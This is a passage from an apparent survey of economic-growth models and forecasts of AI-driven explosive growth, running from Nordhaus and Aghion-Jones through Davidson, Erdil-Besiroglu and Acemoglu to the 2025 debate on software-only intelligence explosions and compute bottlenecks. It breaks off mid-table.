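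The evidence is less one-sided than the count of five negative results to two suggests. The two positive results came from the tests based on shares, which Nordhaus considered perhaps the most useful because errors in price statistics barely affect them. Extrapolating capital's share in a straight line also probably puts the date too late, since in the model the share rises faster as growth speeds up. But nobody knew why capital's share had risen, and housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

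Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics missed a boom in productivity from apps and devices. Nordhaus replied that companies bought 77% of information technology, and that any gains there would show up in the companies' output. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to only about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that even if the statistics understated productivity growth in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate total growth by only 0.025 points. The correct product is 0.25 points, which is not negligible next to average productivity growth of 1.3% but is still far too small to hide a singularity.

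Using data from before 2014 raises a more basic problem. The elasticity measures how easily computers can replace workers, which depends on what computers can do, so it may change once they can do more. The model also includes factories and trucks in slow-growing L, which leaves out the possibility that machines build them faster.

Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021 with the same conclusion but somewhat different tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since continued this testing with twelve indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Capital's share of income was one of the strong indicators, but output and productivity growth were neutral. The lab dropped the test of the capital-output ratio because the ratio might fall in an economy run by machines, as each unit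 of capital produced more and more.

### How automation can leave growth steady

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage in over 200 years of automation. It starts from a puzzle in an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If machines do a share α of the tasks and technology improves at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1%, automation that raises α from one-third to one-half should raise growth from 1.5% to 2%. Yet for most of the twentieth century, American growth and capital's share of income were both roughly stable while automation continued.

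They solve this by making the tasks complements, which brings in Baumol's cost disease. If 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each, and machines take over 50 of the tasks, the workers move to the other 50. Those remaining tasks limit output, but each now has two workers. The automated tasks become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with food.

Suppose that every year machines take over a constant percentage of the tasks that people still do. The number of workers per remaining task then grows exponentially. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year has the same long-run effect as making all workers 2% more productive each year. About half the tasks are automated after 70 years and 90% after 230 years, but growth settles at 2% a year instead of exploding. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, machines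 eventually do nearly everything, yet capital receives only about a third of all income. People earn the other two-thirds for doing a vanishing share of the tasks, because these tasks are essential and hard to expand.

This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also improve, as they did from the plough to the tractor to the combine harvester, growth generally does not stay constant. In one such simulation, growth keeps rising even though capital's share of income does not. Automation also must not outpace investment by too much, or capital's share approaches 100%. Aghion and colleagues say they have no strong view on what determines the pace of automation. They show that growth can be steady with a great deal of automation, but they do not predict that it will be.

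### When their model produces a singularity

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth keeps speeding up without ever becoming infinite if machines do every task in producing goods. Output is then A·K, where A is technology and K is capital. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and capital wears out at rate δ, it grows at

g + s·A − δ

This rate rises as long as technology improves, even if people still do all the research. It requires machines that can also build more machines and everything those machines need.

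A singularity can occur if machines do all the research, even if people still help to produce goods. Better technology raises output, which allows investment in more machines to do more research. The outcome depends on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is below one, output becomes infinite. If β is exactly one, growth is merely exponential, and if β is above one, growth fades unless something else keeps adding research effort.

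Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence that appears first and affects the economy afterwards. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks, and let productivity in the cognitive tasks become infinite. If physical tasks are essential, output does not become infinite too unless the AI can also improve physical technology without limit. Power stations, for example, have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics restrict further gains. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not visibly accelerate.

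But even if bottlenecks rule out infinite output, the ceiling can be high enough to allow an economic transformation. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½ and productivity becomes infinite in 90% of them. If workers and machines stay in their current tasks, output rises tenfold. If they can all move to the remaining 10%, it rises a hundredfold. Over fifty years, a hundredfold increase is growth of more than 9% a year, far faster than the United States has ever grown over such a period.

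Their other objection is that companies might stop paying for the parts of innovation that need people. If AI invented things so quickly that every product was immediately obsolete, companies could no longer profit from those parts.

### Jones's model of ideas that get harder to find

The value of β matters so much because of a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the earlier growth theory of Paul Romer, a given number of researchers raised technology by a constant percentage each year, so doubling the number of researchers doubled the growth rate. But the number of researchers had risen enormously since the Second World War without any such increase in growth. Jones replaced Romer's assumption with one that can be written as

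growth rate of technology = S / A^β

where S is research effort, in suitable units, and A is the level of technology. With β at zero, this is Romer's model. With β above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last, and technology can grow steadily only if research effort grows β times as fast.

If β is 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. If research effort then stops growing, technology keeps improving, but the rate of improvement halves after 25 years and falls to a quarter of its original level after 75.

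Economists call this growth "semi-endogenous". Research causes it, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth. A country can raise growth for a while by moving more of its people into research, but not forever. The model therefore predicts that growth will slow toward zero if the population stops growing. The same equation allows much faster growth if machines can do research, because S can include machines as well as people.

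### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers. They calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as the number of researchers it could have hired.

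The measure of progress in chip technology is the number of transistors per chip, which has doubled about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many effective researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

Bloom and colleagues compared the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research that went into improving them. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research productivity fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, they counted new drugs and the years of life that better treatment saved. Research productivity for drug approvals fell by 3.5% a year, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. For cancer, it fell by a factor of 1.2 measured against all published studies and 4.8 measured against clinical trials alone. But cancer research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s,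 so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

Across the American economy, effective research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. Chips seem to be the worst case when judged only by the fall in research productivity, which was faster than the economy's. But chips also improved far more, with the number of transistors growing by about 35% a year while the economy's technology grew by less than 2%.

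| | Growth of the technology | Fall in research productivity | β | Extra research for each further doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% a year | 6.8% a year | 0.2 | about 15% |
| Whole economy | about 1.6% a year | 5.1% a year | 3.1 | about 760% |

The 18-fold increase in chip research covered about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only slightly more research than the one before. Doubling the economy's technology once more at the same pace would take almost nine times the research effort of the previous doubling. The same division gives a β of roughly 4 for crops.

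These values of β depend on the unit of measurement. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, the technology has improved half as fast and β is 0.4 instead of 0.2. This makes it risky to compare fields, or to apply a figure for chips to AI software. The fall in research productivity is harder to dispute, because it appears with many different measures.

### Machines as researchers

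If machines take over research gradually, growth in Jones's model speeds up but doesn't explode. If they take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, as in the earlier example, a constant number of human researchers becomes about 2% more effective every year. With β at 3.1, technology then improves by about 0.65% a year forever.

Growth can explode if the number of machine researchers rises with output. Aghion and colleagues derive the condition for an elasticity of one between tasks. Let α be the share of goods production that machines do, and r the share of research that they do. If better technology raises output in proportion, there is a singularity when

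r / (1 − α) > β

The left side measures how strongly better technology increases research effort. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. Some of the extra output is invested in more machines, which raise output again, for a total gain of 1/(1 − α) percent. Research effort rises by r times that amount. If this is more than β, research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

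Combining this condition with the β of 3.1 gives the following results when machines do all the research:

| Share of goods production that machines do | Gain in output from 1% better technology | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5% | Growth fades |
| One-half | 2% | Growth fades |
| 68% | 3.1% | Steady growth |
| 80% | 5% | Singularity |

Capital's share of income is usually about one-third, so by this calculation automating all research would not make growth explode if the rest of the economy stayed the same. Machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of the work of producing goods, much of which is physical. If they did only half of the research, they would have to do 84% of goods production. Falling research productivity is therefore a serious objection to an explosion through research alone, but a weak one if machines can also build factories and more machines.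 If machines do everything, the model reaches a singularity however large β is.

Chips look more favourable, because with a β of 0.2, research that grew in proportion to chip performance would easily outpace the rising difficulty. But that estimate comes from decades in which the industry also kept building new and more expensive factories.

The condition also assumes that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. If they are complements, automating less than 100% of them is not enough, because the tasks still done by humans are bottlenecks. Jones later studied these bottlenecks as "weak links".

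The β for machines may differ from the one for people. Discoveries may be getting harder to make partly because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that can absorb a whole field's literature would have less of this problem. But if the easy discoveries are running out, machines will face the same scarcity. With capital's share of production at one-third and all research automated, β would have to fall from 3.1 to below 1.5 for growth to explode.

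## 2021–2024: explosive growth becomes a quantitative forecast

Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers estimated the probability and timing of explosive growth. Most of their forecasts depend on one change to the standard growth models, which is to assume that machines could do everything workers do. At present a country can spend its output on more machines but not on more workers. With that change, it could use its output to buy everything it needs to produce more.

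### Machines that build machines

Take an economy that produces 100 units a year with machines worth 200 units. It invests 30% of its output in new machines, and 5% of its machines wear out every year. Suppose first that a fixed number of people have to run the machines, and that the elasticity of output with respect to machines is 0.3. Doubling the machines then adds only 23% to output but doubles the number that wear out. Eventually all investment replaces worn-out machines, and output levels off at about 160 units.

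Now let machines do the workers' jobs as well. Output becomes

Y = A·K + B·L

where K is the stock of machines, A is what each unit of machines produces in a year, and B·L is what people produce. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and machines wear out at rate d, then

dK/dt = s·(A·K + B·L) − d·K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock of machines:

s·A − d + s·B·L/K

The number of people is fixed, so the last term shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, and growth settles at s·A − d. In the example A is 0.5, because machines worth 200 units produce 100 units a year. Growth is then 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year, and it continues even if nobody invents anything. If better technology also raises A by 1% a year, growth speeds up from 11% a year to 21% after fifty years.

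The table compares output in the three cases. The last two columns leave out the small amount that people still produce.

| Years | People have to run the machines | Machines replace people | Machines replace people and A rises by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 272 | 325 |
| 20 | 135 | 739 | 1,244 |
| 50 | 152 | 14,800 | 228,000 |

The result depends heavily on A. If A is 0.5, a machine takes two years to produce its own value, counting the mines, factories and power stations needed to build it. If A is 0.1, it would take ten years, and machines would wear out faster than they could produce replacements. Growth theory alone cannot determine how large A would be.

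### Automating production and automating research

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, most recently revised in September 2025), Trammell and Korinek used this model to separate two kinds of automation. They conclude that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if robots do not become cheap. As long as robots can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

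A common objection is that land and minerals are limited. Trammell and Korinek therefore add a fixed natural resource that earns 5% of income, with an elasticity of substitution of one. In their formula, full automation still raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year if technology improves by 1% a year. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, but the elasticity is less certain. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for energy are often well below one in the short run and rise over longer periods. If the economy doubles every few years, there may not be enough time for substitution to become easier.

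The effects of automating research are less certain. If people still have to help produce goods, growth can sustain itself only if the return to research is at least 1, and Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole economy imply a return of about one-third. At that return, if the population grows by 1% a year, automating all research would raise long-run technology growth from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year.

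Trammell and Korinek give reasons why machines might do better than this. The average human researcher may have become less able as the profession grew, whereas companies could run many copies of the best AI researcher. Correcting for that decline raises the estimated return to about three-fifths, which is still below 1. On the other hand, research may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job, and even a million brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

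Even if growth eventually fades, a long burst could come first. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling every ten months. The burst might last long enough to produce the robots that automate everything else.

### A one-in-ten chance by 2100

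In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the theory to estimate the probability of explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years, instead of every 20 to 30.

Historical data can support a forecast of either steady or explosive growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only about 500 more to reach 3%. One curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047.

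Davidson did not trust that extrapolation, because the feedback loop behind it had stopped. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. AI workers would restore it, since more output could buy more of them.

The evidence for this reading of history is suggestive but limited. Among five regions long isolated from one another, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and geography could explain part of the match. The fitted curve also fails to predict how quickly growth rose around the Industrial Revolution.

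Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one-third chance that it then does. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Without such AI, Davidson expected growth to slow as population growth slows.

Physical limits affect the second of these numbers. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck, such as extracting materials or running physical experiments, would keep growth below 30%. We can't infer much about how fast people or robots can build chip factories from China's decades of nearly 10% annual growth, or from populations of bacteria that can double in minutes. Davidson admitted that he had spent very little time on the issue, although much of the disagreement with economists is about it.

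### From training compute to takeoff time

Two years later, Davidson asked how long the transition would take. The start is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the end is AI that could automate all of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumed that AI can do more tasks the more effective compute goes into training it:

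effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10^36 operations to train AI able to do every cognitive task and 10^32 to train AI able to do 20% of them. The gap is a factor of 10,000, though Davidson considered any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

Davidson then estimated how quickly companies would cross this gap. He expected investment to surge once AI could do about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI computation would double every three years, computation per dollar would also double about every three years at first, and software quality would double every 2.2 years. Companies could gain another factor of ten by putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. Together, these changes would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in about eight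 years.

AI also speeds up the process by doing some of the work. As in Aghion and colleagues' model, people move to the remaining tasks, which limit the gain. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With Davidson's guess of two-thirds for the elasticity of substitution, the factor is at most 1/(1 − x)³, however much AI labour is available. Automating half of all tasks raises output by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters raises it by a factor of 4 to 64. Automation speeds up research on chips and software in the same way, so each step across the gap makes the next one faster.

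| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median when all inputs are uncertain | 3 |

In the last calculation, one run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5.

The model includes physical limits, but their size is a guess. Some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. For software research, the equipment that matters is the chips available for experiments.

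Several of the growth rates in Davidson's model now look too slow, and faster ones would shorten the takeoff. Davidson's figures imply that the amount of computation the world buys each year doubles about every 18 months at first, while the computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled every ten months. For software, Davidson started from a doubling time of 2.5 years, but Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency that triples every year. The model also leaves out training data and the delays between developing an AI system and using it, which probably makes its takeoff too fast.

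### How cheap an artificial worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tested the economic argument against nine objections. Their simplest calculation has no technological progress at all. Growth equals the fraction of output that people invest, multiplied by the yearly output from each dollar of capital. In the United States, $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion a year, or 29 cents per dollar. If a dollar can also buy artificial workers, it may yield much more. With the best split, 70 cents of each dollar go into AI workers and 30 cents into other capital, and growth is

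g ≈ 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

where s is the fraction of output invested and c is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work.

They estimated c at $15,000, from the price of chips and a guess at how much computation the brain performs. Each dollar then yields about $1.50 a year, and an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6%.

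The estimate of c includes computation but not robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot cost about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, c would be $115,000 and growth would be about 7% a year. Many jobs don't require a body, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the example shows how much the forecast depends on robots.

They also considered whether land, energy or equipment could run short. Growth had sped up about 30-fold since farming began before it met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. From this, they estimated a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lowered that estimate because sunlight and habitable land would allow the economy to grow at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold expansion would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. But plenty of sunlight does not mean that anyone can build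 solar panels and power lines that fast. Their argument about speed relied mainly on China's record, which includes single years of about 15% growth, and on help from AI.

Regulation could also block explosive growth, but they expected the profits from AI to make bans hard to maintain. England once prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers defeated both bans.

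Erdil and Besiroglu gave each objection a probability of preventing explosive growth:

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10–33% each | Regulation; shortages of land, energy or equipment; slow automation; AI that does not reliably do what people want; errors in economic statistics |
| 1–10% each | Research harder than expected; preference for human-made goods; earlier technologies did not speed up growth; fundamental physical limits |

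If the objections were independent, these ranges would imply a 9–57% chance that none of them held. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the objections would tend to hold or fail together, because powerful AI would help overcome many bottlenecks at once. They concluded that if AI could do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not", meaning a probability of 33–66%.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%

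Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicted a very small effect over the next ten years. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small improvements. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 14% cheaper, it frees 0.14% of the economy's resources for other uses. The total gain is therefore the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the steps:

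1. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, according to Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23% of these, a figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. That leaves 20% × 23%, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. The final result implies that AI lowers the cost of these tasks by about 14.3% on average.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.3%, or 0.66%, over ten years.

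The first draft had put the limit at 0.71%, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) reported. Acemoglu argued that even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Other tasks depend more on context and have no objective measure of success that an AI could learn from.

The essay's main criticism is that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but left out the most important ways AI could raise growth. The inputs also become outdated quickly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* later used the same method with a wider range of occupations.

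### Why the estimates are so far apart

The forecasts partly concern different questions. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity within ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen to growth this century if AI could replace most workers. Productivity could rise by 0.66% by 2034, as Acemoglu estimated, and growth could still explode later, for example in 2060.

Acemoglu's formula would not predict explosive growth even with better AI. If AI affected every task in the economy and still lowered costs by 14.3%, productivity would rise by 14.3% in total, or about 1.3% a year for ten years. Larger savings would raise that figure, but it would still be a one-time gain.

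The case for explosive growth also assumes that AI can replace workers completely and that people invest the extra output in more AI workers and their equipment. Acemoglu's calculation adds up the savings in existing tasks but leaves out this reinvestment, an omission that matters more as AI becomes able to do whole jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes reinvestment but assumes that factories, power stations and robots can multiply as fast as investors can pay for them. The faster the economy grows, the more that assumption matters.

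Later work has paid more attention to the cost of robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a calculation by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each lead to growth of 30% a year. It also reports that, among people who expect AI to keep improving, those with a background in economics tend to expect chips and robots to drive an acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Those from computer science, mathematics and physics more often expect software to improve itself within 3 to 12 months, before the physical economy has changed much.

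## 2025: whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips

The forecast that AI could improve itself within 3 to 12 months assumes that it would need few new chips. In the software-only loop, AI systems find algorithms that let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these find further algorithms. In 2025 several researchers used data from AI research to estimate whether this loop would speed up or fade. Some of their estimates implied that it would speed up and others that it would fade.

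### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who had by then moved to the research group Forethought, explain the loop with a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

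| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles. Progress therefore speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

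If the return to research is r, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do that research, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last only if r is above 1. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Return to research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times better |
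|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 300 days |
| 1 | the same | 150 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | about 73 days |

Even a feedback loop that weakens over time can therefore produce a year of rapid progress. Eth and Davidson thought a 30-fold gain in a year would roughly match the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which came from both better software and more chips.

They guessed that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. In 2025, a company with enough chips to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. But if the first automated researchers each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

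The return to research must eventually fall, but Eth and Davidson doubted that progress would reach its limit just above human ability. Humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Companies will also probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so better algorithms might greatly reduce the computation needed.

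### Estimates of the return to research

Since r is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from data on human research, before AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
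| Reinforcement learning, measured by the training data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these, with a plausible range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. The figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it tools, which multiply the gains from better training. They also leave out improvements that add new abilities instead of saving computation. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might double r, so they guessed a value between 1 and 4. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments. The final range includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes.

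Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used a statistical method from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho, which starts with a wide range of possible values for r and narrows it with data. The data for AI usually give only an average rate of progress, not yearly measurements, so the range stays wide. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but values below 1 remained plausible.

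Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use a design feature called residual connections, which owes much to research on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore also calculated r from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the algorithmic efficiency of language models roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computation made up about two-thirds of research spending, so

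r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly at the threshold, but it describes a company whose chip supply was growing quickly. On a fixed stock of chips, only research labour can grow. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation is one, labour's one-third share reduces the effective return to a third of r, or about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.5. With this adjustment, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1.

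Faster software progress would raise r. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho estimated software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. With tenfold progress, the OpenAI calculation gives an r of 2. An elasticity of one cuts that to a third, or 0.67, so r would have to start above 3 to pass the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments.

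### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The compute objection is that someone eventually has to test ideas on real chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gave the example that if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A commenter replied that the ratio of researchers to computation had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive, but less so if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

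Whitfill and Wu tested both versions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In their model, the condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The return to research is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | The return to research, multiplied by labour's weight in research, is above 1 |
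| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

They considered the last condition implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have started an explosion without any help from AI.

Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements for some years and from job advertisements and salary websites for others. They used cloud providers' chip rental prices as the price of computation. They had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that it always equalled one-third of training computation, a ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

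The estimate is based on how much more computation companies use per employee when computation gets cheaper relative to wages. If it gets 1% cheaper and they use 2% more, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computation strong substitutes. When they counted frontier experiments instead of computation, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for things that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

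A made-up company shows how the same data can support both results. Computation becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and the company, with no extra staff, uses 100 times as much of it. Measured in computation, the company responded strongly to the lower price, with an elasticity of 2. But its largest training run has also become 100 times bigger, so a frontier experiment, meaning one the size of that run, costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of them, so the elasticity measured in frontier experiments is 0.

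| Data | Elasticity with computation as the input | Elasticity with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All observations, with another way of calculating computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The estimate for frontier experiments has a bigger problem. If research computation is always one-third of training computation, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much. But if the first equation was right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have affected its result, and the result changed completely. Whitfill and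 Wu do not say which version is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Experiments may not have to be so large. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. If small experiments are that informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computation needed for one full-size run. But this alone would not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, because a thousandfold saving increases the number of experiments only once, while the number of AI researchers keeps growing. To remove the bottleneck, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the final run.

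Small experiments can also mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a model as good as GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on such models. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so neither would limit the other, and an explosion would again depend on whether the return to research is above 1. This argument holds if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. If they have to test every idea with as much computation as the newest model takes, better algorithms make the test model more capable but do not allow more tests.

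Training time could also slow the loop, since leading models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggested that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could finish the next training run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against an assumption in the debate so far, that the algorithmic progress researchers produce would help equally on any number of chips. An earlier study had estimated that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper investigates which inventions produced this gain.

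The researchers replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the improvements and the switch from LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, made training 7.9 times more efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements overlap.

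The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
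|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Choosing a better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help about equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For very small models, all the improvements together may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved over a similar period. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new algorithms may therefore have come from a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

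A toy formula shows what this would mean for a fixed stock of chips:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. An algorithm improves capability only if there is enough compute to use it.

| Situation | A | T | Capability |
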